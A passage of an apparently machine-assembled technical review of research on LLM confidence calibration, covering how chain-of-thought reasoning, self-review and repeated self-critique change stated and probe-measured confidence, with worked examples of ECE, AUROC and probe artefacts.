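| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploration or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

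Without exploration or backtracking in the chain of thought, calibration was about as bad as with no chain of thought, though the ranking of answers by confidence suffered less. Telling the model to reason about its confidence helped little, so most of the benefit came from reasoning about the question.

This supports the idea that the model's stated confidence reflects how much doubt and how many alternatives its text contains. It is weaker evidence that exploration in particular is the cause, because the edited chains were one-sided arguments for the model's own answer, which would make any reader more confident. The published example had also lost its expressions of doubt and most of its length. Still, removing exploration did more harm than removing the doubtful phrases alone, so the loss of those phrases can't explain the whole effect.

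Removing those phrases worsened ECE but improved AUROC, because on TriviaQA the model then stated 95% or 65% confidence for almost every answer, and the answers at 95% were generally right.

Ordinary models benefited from the same style of reasoning when Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's chains in the prompt as examples. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 improved less. The effect therefore does not require special training, although the examples came from a model that had it.

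### Forcing a model to reason before it reports confidence

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning directly. Podolak and Verma asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to answer 270 open-ended questions, mostly on facts and mathematics, and to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. They used the "Wait" method to keep the model reasoning until its token budget ran out.

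Without reasoning, stated confidence was little better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.56). With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, but accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

Podolak and Verma describe this as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Average confidence stayed at about 95% on right answers and fell to about 80% on wrong ones. At 63% accuracy, those figures imply an overall average of about 89%, which is 26 points too high. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite this result, since reasoning made the model's stated confidence much more useful for sorting answers but left it far too high.

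In the same study, the confidence the model stated in a single reasoned answer was compared with semantic entropy over ten short answers given without reasoning. Both methods used about the same number of tokens, but semantic entropy was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.84 on facts and 0.86 against 0.73 on mathematics. The reasoned answer was more accurate than the short answers, especially in mathematics (56% against 25%).

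They conclude from these results that the model has no hidden sense of its uncertainty, and that its confidence summarises the alternatives in the chain. To check this, they showed the chains to GPT-4o-mini and had it predict R1-Distill's final answer. At 3,400 tokens, the spread of its predictions detected errors almost as well as R1-Distill's own confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

The idea that stated confidence summarizes the chain fits the results from edited chains well, but the claim that the model has no hidden signal goes too far. The two scores in the reader test correlated at only 0.57, so they often differed on individual answers, and GPT-4o-mini may have known some of the facts itself. A low AUROC before reasoning shows that the model doesn't state its uncertainty, but it may still have some. Yax and colleagues, for instance, trained models to predict their accuracy before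 answering, and the predictions were far better than what untrained models stated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds unused information after reasoning as well. On factual questions, a linear probe at the boundary between chain and answer was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, even on benchmarks the probe wasn't trained on.

### A claim of drift that its own numbers contradict

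*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that a little reasoning improves calibration but more worsens it, as the model sticks to its first hypothesis and generates support for it. The study used 47 trap questions, such as "If all A are B and all B are C, are all C A?" Llama-3.1-8B answered them under four prompts, ranging from no visible reasoning to trying several approaches and checking the work, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. A 70B model was also tested, but only without reasoning.

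The table gives their figures for the 8B model. Mean confidence is accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, checked | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

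The last column can't be right. In ECE, gaps in opposite directions can't cancel each other as they do in an overall average. Whatever the bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b|\;\ge\;\Big|\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)\Big|=|\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc}|$$

ECE cannot be smaller than the gap, so a gap of 0.493 requires an ECE of at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044. Every row has the same problem, as does the one for the 70B model. Even if the reported ECEs were correct, they are highest with brief reasoning and lowest with the most reasoning, whereas under the drift hypothesis they would fall and then rise.

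Confidence was close to its maximum under every prompt. The gap between confidence and accuracy halved from no reasoning to the most reasoning because accuracy rose. The only apparent drift, from brief to step-by-step reasoning, amounts to three or four answers if each prompt had 40 to 50 valid responses, as the paper estimates. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and the rest may include many of the hedged replies.

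The theory assumes that the first hypothesis determines whether the answer is right, yet accuracy rose by 28 points with reasoning. A model may well stick with an early mistake on some questions, but this experiment doesn't show that longer reasoning makes that more common.

### A second look at the reasoning

Review can change confidence without touching the answer, which makes its effect on calibration easier to isolate. Mei and colleagues gave a fresh session of the same model its earlier reasoning and asked how likely the original answer was to be correct. They tried three prompts:

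- a neutral one, which included the model's earlier confidence;
- one that told the model to find flaws, also with the earlier confidence;
- the same request to find flaws, with the earlier confidence removed.

On GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA together, the neutral prompt slightly raised average ECE, and both requests to find flaws lowered it.

In one example, a model dated an artwork commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The confidence fell to 20% after a review showed that the reasoning relied on guesses about the artists' lives.

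Review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled. Claude had been the best-calibrated model before review, so it had less room to improve.

These improvements could occur without review identifying which answers were wrong. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence in every answer. If review lowers every number to 60%, ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while AUROC stays at 0.5. A request to find flaws could have this effect, and on StrategyQA, where the models did better, the harshest prompt failed to lower ECE. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but no ranking measure such as AUROC, so their results can't show whether review detected errors or just lowered confidence overall.

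### Repeated self-critique

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) let models revise both their answers and their confidence over five rounds, with all earlier rounds in view. Llama's confidence fell on every benchmark, while Qwen's rose. Confidence stayed mostly steady in two distilled reasoning models. These shifts look more like general tendencies of each model than responses to evidence about individual answers, since such evidence would be unlikely to lower one model's confidence and raise another's regardless of subject. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness.

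On average, self-critique worsened both ECE and AUROC on factual questions and helped slightly in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.238 on a set of factual comparisons and from 0.226 to 0.238 on StrategyQA, with almost no change in AUROC. On altered mathematics problems, ECE stayed at 0.61.

The mathematics result for the distilled 7B Qwen model needs caution. The model answered 65% of the problems correctly, with an ECE of 0.480 before critique and 0.516 after. Overconfidence alone can't produce values this high, because stating 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 0.35. The model must have given very low confidence to many correct answers, or the scoring may have misread some replies.

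Training models on critiques worked better than asking them to critique themselves. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GPT-4o's comments about whether the models' confidence suited their reasoning. On StrategyQA, the distilled model's ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.176 and its AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.630, but the training made little difference on the factual comparisons. GPT-4o had seen reference solutions when it wrote the comments, so the training supplied outside information that self-critique lacks.

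### Better ranking with worse calibration

A verification pass can also produce a probability that the model doesn't state itself. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, showed five models their chosen answers to multiple-choice questions and computed P(True). The baseline was the answer's length-normalised probability. In this selection of results, the baseline comes first.

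| Model | Benchmark | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 → 0.886 | 0.166 → 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 → 0.667 | 0.123 → 0.351 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 0.547 → 0.759 | 0.134 → 0.064 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 → 0.494 | 0.399 → 0.340 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 → 0.363 | 0.040 → 0.591 |

Ranking and calibration both improved for Phi-2 and both got worse for TinyLlama. For Qwen2.5-7B, ranking improved but calibration got worse, while for the distilled DeepSeek model, calibration improved but ranking got worse. The Qwen result is more useful than the DeepSeek one because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking.

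The large gain on ARC-Challenge partly reflects a weak baseline. A scoring rule chose each answer by picking the option whose text had the highest average token probability. The models never wrote answers themselves, so verification may have caught options that Qwen would not have chosen. Summing the token log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave AUROCs of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge and 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second pass. The TruthfulQA figure is higher than the one from verification.

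With newer models, review can have little to improve. In the TriviaQA test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence given with the answer already had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. A second call that asked how likely the same answer was to be true raised ECE from 0.029 to 0.133 for DeepSeek and from 0.048 to 0.075 for Sonnet. DeepSeek became underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.776 and an accuracy of 0.909. AUROC fell to 0.920 for DeepSeek and rose to 0.959 for Sonnet, but neither change is reliable because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet only eight.

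Rewording the second request without changing its meaning shifted the confidence scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that accepts answers above a fixed confidence therefore needs a new threshold, checked on labelled questions, whenever someone adds a review step or rewrites its prompt.

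## Can self-review push internal confidence to its maximum while answers get less reliable?

Experiments have shown parts of this pattern, but none has clearly shown all of it. Showing a model its own earlier answer can raise its confidence in that answer without giving it any new information. In one small model, repeated self-criticism lowered accuracy and increased overconfidence. Both findings rely on output probabilities to measure confidence. The evidence from activations is weaker because a probe fitted on first answers may stop measuring correctness when the model reviews them.

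### The missing experiment

A direct test would have one model answer the same questions immediately, answer them after step-by-step reasoning, and review an earlier answer. It would measure accuracy, answer-token entropy and the score of a correctness probe in each condition. No published experiment appears to do all of this, but several do part of it. For example, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) compares the entropy of second attempts with a baseline, both in a "Second Chance Game" and after a neutral request to redo the question.

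| Study | Conditions | Signals besides accuracy | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Direct answer, chain of thought | First-token entropy, probe | Review |
| Tran | Short answer, re-ask | Token probability, stated confidence, P(True), frozen probe | Chain of thought |
| Kumaran and colleagues, on error detection | Short answer, verification, correction | Token probability, stated confidence, probe | Chain of thought |
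| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Chain of thought, review | Stated confidence, sample agreement, probe | Direct answer |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Reasoning, second pass with a cue to reconsider | Average token entropy | Direct answer, probe |
| *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* | Baseline answer, second attempt | Answer entropy | Chain of thought, probe |

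Tran's re-ask comes closest to this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B lost a little accuracy while its token probability and probe score rose, but the frozen probe seemed to track whether the model kept its answer. Nobody has measured how review changes the model's belief about whether its answer is correct. Activations that distinguish right answers from wrong ones before a review may not do so afterwards, and finding out would require a probe fitted to the post-review condition.

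### Three changes behind one word

When researchers report saturation after a review, average confidence may have risen, the scores may have stopped ranking right answers above wrong ones, or more answers may be wrong. Each can happen alone or with the others.

Suppose a model gets 15 of 20 questions right, and a probe gives its answers these scores:

| Probe score | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
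| 0.55 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 |

Accuracy and the average score are both 0.75. With ten bins of equal width, ECE is the average of 0.05, 0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.08. The right answer has the higher score in 61.5 of the 75 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, counting ties as half, so AUROC is 0.82.

After the model reviews its answers, 14 of the 20 are right. The probe now gives 0.97 to six answers (four right), 0.98 to eight (six right) and 0.99 to six (four right). All the scores fall in the top bin, so ECE is the average score minus accuracy, 0.98 − 0.70 = 0.28. AUROC is 42/84, or 0.5.

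Each middle row of the next table has one change. In the second row, the five scores become 0.970, 0.975, 0.980, 0.985 and 0.990, in the same order. In the third, three of the four answers at every score are right. In the fourth, one right answer with a score of 0.65 becomes wrong.

| Case | Accuracy | Average score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
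| Only the average rises | 75% | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Only the ranking is lost | 75% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Only accuracy falls | 70% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| All three | 70% | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

ECE barely distinguishes a loss of ranking, which makes the confidence score useless, from a drop in accuracy, which leaves the score as useful as before. Rescaling can correct a rise in average confidence, but until someone does that, the higher scores do a lot of practical damage. For example, a system that accepts every answer scored 0.8 or more would accept eight answers before the review, all of them right, and all 20 afterwards, including six wrong ones.

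The correlation between probe score and answer-token entropy is even less informative. Suppose that before the review, the five groups have entropies of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 nats, from the lowest score to the highest. The correlation is −0.8, so higher scores mostly go with lower entropy. If the three groups after the review have entropies of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the correlation is −1, but if they have 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, it is 0. Changing each entropy by only 0.01 nats moves the correlation from −1 to 0, yet in both cases six of the 20 answers are wrong and the probe scores don't distinguish them from the correct ones.

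A model's confidence scores can be almost unrelated to whether its answers are correct. Zhao showed Qwen2.5-7B its own final answers to 300 GSM8K problems and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.019, and the 221 answers with the highest scores were 62.4% accurate, about the same as all 300. These scores are stated confidence, not internal confidence, and there are no earlier scores to compare them with, so the model's confidence may not have tracked correctness before the review either.

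### The earlier answer as evidence for itself

If merely seeing its earlier answer makes a model more confident, hiding that answer should remove the effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using Gemma 3 12B and 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was correct for a city.

1. The model chose an option. The researchers recorded its probability for each option, rescaled to improve calibration.
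2. A second prompt repeated the exchange with either the model's answer or "xx" in its place. It also described another model of known accuracy, which didn't exist, and gave that model's answer. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also "xx".
3. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded its new confidence in the option it had first chosen.

They compared that confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian observer, which starts from the model's first confidence and updates on the advice, assuming the advice is as accurate as stated. Positive numbers mean the model was more confident than this observer.

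| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None ("xx") | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With no advice, the ideal observer gets no new information, so its confidence stays the same. The 0.210 is therefore the average rise in confidence when the model could see its own answer. The model never changed an answer in that condition, so its accuracy can't have changed, which makes this a clear case of the first change (higher average confidence) without the third.

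The model changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. Those figures average over the three kinds of advice, and most of the changes came after advice that disagreed with its answer. Without advice, the model changed 0% of its answers when they were shown and, by subtraction, about 12% when they were hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that the model copied its earlier answer without reading the question. They gave it a task it always gets right, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was shown, so it was reading the question. But it kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, which suggests that copying plays some part, although advice may have encouraged the model to keep the answer in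 some of those trials.

The gap might also have arisen because the model gives more weight to anything in the prompt than to what it has to recall. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model had nothing to recall. The gap remained: the model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The gap disappeared when the model was told that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed 33.2% of the answers when it could see them and 31.3% when it couldn't. A model that used evidence well would do the opposite and give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least a second opinion, than to its own, which adds no new information.

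GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their earlier answers were visible. Seeing the earlier answer is therefore the best-supported explanation for any rise in confidence during self-review. But the answers were short and included no reasoning, and confidence was measured from the output. The comparison was also with an ideal observer rather than with the truth, so it doesn't show whether confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

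A reasoned answer adds more text to a model's context, and small models can follow the last line of that text even when the reasoning contradicts it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), models read finished solutions to GSM8K problems in which every step was correct but the final line gave a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63–100% of cases. The rate was 30% for Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B.

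Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when that part included the answer line, and by 4 points when Garcia had removed the line. A small model asked to review its own solution may therefore mostly copy the old answer. This resembles implicit answer conditioning, where a visible conclusion makes the answer token easy to predict. Garcia's solutions came from the benchmark, not from the models, so this effect, unlike the one in the latitude experiment, doesn't depend on the model treating the text as its own. It should also weaken in larger models, at least on arithmetic this easy.

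### Settling down is not the same as being right

Repeated answers can also become stable because each one influences the next. *From Drift to Coherence* has a model generate a sequence of answers to one question and tracks its probabilities for the options. A coherent sequence should be a martingale, meaning that the next answer may move the model's belief either way but should not move it on average:

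$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{t+1}(a)\mid \text{answers so far}\big]=p_t(a)$$

Early in the sequence, the models' beliefs drifted, which violated this rule, but they then settled into a stable distribution. Supplying a seed answer at the start made them settle sooner without reducing accuracy.

The rule is a weak safeguard against self-reinforcement, because a model can satisfy it and still treat its own guesses as evidence. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and then draws an answer at random. If drawing A raises the probability of A to 0.9, the rule requires that drawing B lower it to 0.233, because $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.233=0.7$. The average probability of A is still 0.7, but the model is now more confident in whichever answer it drew, with A rising from 0.7 to 0.9 or B from 0.3 to 0.767.

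### Does a model recognise its own text?

In the latitude experiment, the model was told whose answer it was seeing, and it could not have recognised a single-letter answer by its style. With longer text, a model may recognise its own writing without being told. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models, which have had further training after learning to predict text, recognise their own output and react to it, and that entropy is an informative sign of this.

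The study groups a model's activations by how surprising the last token was and by how uncertain the model is about the next one (its entropy). Both quantities trace orderly curves through activation space. Moving activations along the entropy curve barely changed the output's entropy, but the internal representation of surprise did affect it.

This suggests that a model's own text could lower its entropy without any check of the answer. That text contains few tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If the lack of such tokens makes the next prediction sharper, a review of the text will start from lower entropy whether the answer is right or wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether this effect extends to a confidence score in a review, and it gives no reason to expect a correctness probe's score to rise as well.

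### Confidence under repeated self-improvement

If one review raises a model's confidence a little, the next might raise it further. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two models criticise and revise their answers over several rounds on all 57 subjects of MMLU. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each answered either without visible reasoning or after a chain of thought limited to 128 or 512 tokens. The researchers measured confidence from the output probabilities.

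Llama-2's results come closest to the full pattern. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell over the rounds and ended lower than with any other method, and it was more overconfident by the fifth round. Its ECE was lower with a chain of thought. The distilled model's accuracy fell slightly at first and then improved, but its calibration didn't improve and seems to have got worse.

Huang and colleagues found that answers given with high confidence were right less often after five rounds than after one. They point to this as one sign of overconfidence, but it can happen without any answer getting worse. In the worked example above, all four answers with scores over 0.9 are right before the review. If the review raises only the average score, all 20 answers score over 0.9 and 15 of them are right. Accuracy in the top group then falls from 100% to 75%, although no answer has changed.

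The calibration errors are also suspiciously large. Llama-2's ECE reportedly rose to at most 0.7, and the distilled model's was higher. Overconfidence alone could produce an ECE near 0.7 only if accuracy were about 30% or lower, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. Either these models could hardly do the task in this format, or something probably went wrong in reading their answers or probabilities. One late drop in Llama-2's accuracy occurred because the longer chains ran out of room in its 4,096-token context.

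Recalibrating the probabilities once, after the last round, lowered ECE much more than doing it before the first round or after each one. The abstract calls the round-by-round method the best, but the results and conclusion favour a single correction at the end. This is consistent with confidence drifting as the model rereads its own answers, which would undo an early correction. The experiment doesn't measure whether confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It also never hides the earlier answers, so it can't separate the effect of seeing an old answer from the effects of the criticism and the growing text.

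### When being questioned makes answers waver

Self-review can also make answers less accurate. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell in all seven, by 4.9 points to 79.2% for GPT-4o and by 20.4 points to 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

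The Llama model overturned 58.8% of its right answers. The two accuracies imply that it also overturned about 67% of its wrong ones, so it changed most of its answers, right and wrong alike. Over ten rounds of the same question, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times, which a model that had become certain of its first answer wouldn't do.

To see what happens inside, Zhang and colleagues used a tuned lens, which translates the activation at each layer into scores for the next token. For layer $\ell$, it computes

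$$\mathrm{CS}_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ are fitted for that layer, and the rest is the model's own final step. Comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" shows which answer scores higher at each layer. In the Llama models, the higher-scoring answer switched between layers an average of 14.1% of the time after "Are you sure?", compared with 8.3% when the model first answered.

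This counts against the idea that review generally drives internal confidence to its maximum, but it doesn't rule out near-maximum confidence at the output. The switches happen between layers while the model computes a single token, so a model can switch twice and still give its final choice a probability of 0.99.

The result probably differs from the latitude experiment because the request was worded differently. The latitude prompt told the model it could change its answer if it wanted to. "Are you sure?" implies that something is wrong, and in Llama 3 8B it produced layer-by-layer scores much like those after "You are wrong" (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0186, where 0 means identical). That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because early layers that don't yet favour an answer will look alike under any prompt.

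The latitude experiment shows both effects. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's. When the answer was visible, Gemma stayed slightly too confident even after such advice. So a visible answer raises confidence, a hint of disagreement lowers it, and a review prompt usually contains both. Differences in how strongly models respond to each may also explain why, in Zong and colleagues' experiments, repeated self-critique raised one model's stated confidence and lowered another's.

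One result from the BoolQ study conflicts with the idea that the earlier answer serves as evidence. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the conversation one at a time and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. When the model kept a right answer, removing its earlier answer never had the largest effect. The earlier answer could still have had some influence, because this method counts only the part with the largest effect.

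### Could the probe be at fault?

A probe can report saturation when nothing about the model's correctness belief has changed. The simplest way involves only a shift in the activations. Let $z=w^\top h+b$ be a linear probe's raw score, and suppose the review prompt adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, perhaps because the text is longer. Then

$$w^\top(h+\delta)+b=z+w^\top\delta$$

and every raw score moves by the same amount. The scores 0.55 and 0.95 in the worked example correspond to raw scores of 0.20 and 2.94. If the shift is 3.3, they become 3.50 and 6.24, and the probe reports 0.971 and 0.998. Confidence looks saturated, but the order of the answers is unchanged.

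Such a shift is likely because probes pick up features of the text that review changes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict whether an answer is right, so a probe can score well using only these features. Review lengthens the text and may change the answer's form, but the problem stays the same.

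Losing the ranking takes more than a constant shift, but a probe that follows the model's own verdict could lose it too. Lu describes activations as a sum of separate contributions from correctness and from the model's judgement. Let $o$ be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $s$ be 1 if the model accepts the answer and −1 if it rejects it. If the two contributions are at right angles and there is no interaction between them, the score of an ordinary correctness direction is proportional to

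$$\alpha^2 o+\beta^2 s$$

plus noise, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two contributions. Take $\alpha^2=0.2$ and $\beta^2=0.8$. Before review, a right answer that the model accepts scores 1 and a wrong answer that it rejects scores −1. If review leads the model to accept everything, right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0.6. The average has risen, and the gap between right and wrong has shrunk from 2 to 0.4 while the noise is as large as before, so more wrong answers will outrank right ones.

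Yet $\alpha$ is the same, and the activations hold as much information about correctness as before. Lu didn't apply the model to reviews, but Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers when asked to verify them, which shows that a verdict can be this lopsided.

### Controls

Four controls would help to separate a real change from a fault in the measurement.

| Control | What to do | Sign of an artefact |
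|---|---|---|
| Refit for each condition | Train a new probe on reviewed answers, with new labels | The lost ranking comes back |
| Compare raw scores | Look at $z$ before the probe squeezes it | All scores move by about the same amount |
| Match the token position | Read both conditions at the same point, such as the token after the answer | The rise disappears |
| Review another model's answer | Keep the prompt and replace the answer | The score rises just as much |

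Refitting settles the question of ranking but makes the average meaningless. When logistic regression fits the constant $b$, it makes the average score on the training data equal to the share of right answers:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(z_i)=\frac1N\sum_i y_i$$

A probe refitted on reviewed answers that are 70% right will therefore average about 0.70 however certain the model is, so it can't show internal confidence at its maximum. A frozen probe can, but its average may be wrong for the reasons above. With a probe, the testable version of the claim is that review destroys information about which answers are right. A lower AUROC from the refitted probe would be evidence for this.

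The evidence so far suggests that some doubt remains after self-review. The error-detection study by Kumaran and colleagues fitted its probes on activations from the verification prompt itself. The probe for Gemma's verdict separated the errors Gemma flagged from those it missed, so the scores on wrong answers were not all near the maximum. But the study has no matching probe from before the review to compare these scores with.

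*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (Xiao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads several middle layers while a model rates its own answer, then averages the possible ratings by the weight those layers give each one. If the layers together give 9 a weight of 0.6 and 5 a weight of 0.4, the result is 7.4, whereas the model's most likely reply would be 9. The method improved calibration over existing ones on several datasets, so part of the excess confidence may arise only when the model turns its internal state into a single reply.

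Token position matters because a transformer language model's activation at each token depends only on the text up to that point. An activation measured just after the answer can't reflect a review instruction that comes later, but it can reflect the answer's reappearance in a new prompt. An activation measured at the end of the prompt includes both effects. Comparing a first answer measured at one of these positions with a reviewed answer measured at the other would mix the effect of review with the effect of position.

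Ghosh and colleagues found such a mistake in their own code. An early version kept recording after the model had begun to write, so that output tokens leaked into what were supposed to be readings of the prompt. They fixed it and added two checks that would also suit a study of review. One tests the probe on the network's input at the last prompt token, which is the same for every question and should score about 0.5. The other compares it with a classifier that only counts the words in the question. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe did no better than the word counts at the layer where it first became informative. (It was predicting whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether they were right.)

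The last control needs wrong answers that the model finds as plausible as its own. In the test with GPT-4o's wrong answers, Kumaran and colleagues report that Gemma's bias towards "yes" was weaker than with its own answers. They measure the bias by

$$c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where $H$ and $F$ are again the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts, and $z$ is the same conversion as in $d'$. Zero means no bias and negative values mean a lean towards "yes". The value was −1.34 for Gemma's own answers and −0.78 for GPT-4o's plausible wrong ones. But their figures imply that $H$ was about 98% in both cases, so the whole change comes from $F$. The weaker bias therefore only restates the finding that Gemma accepted fewer of GPT-4o's errors, which may simply have been easier to reject.
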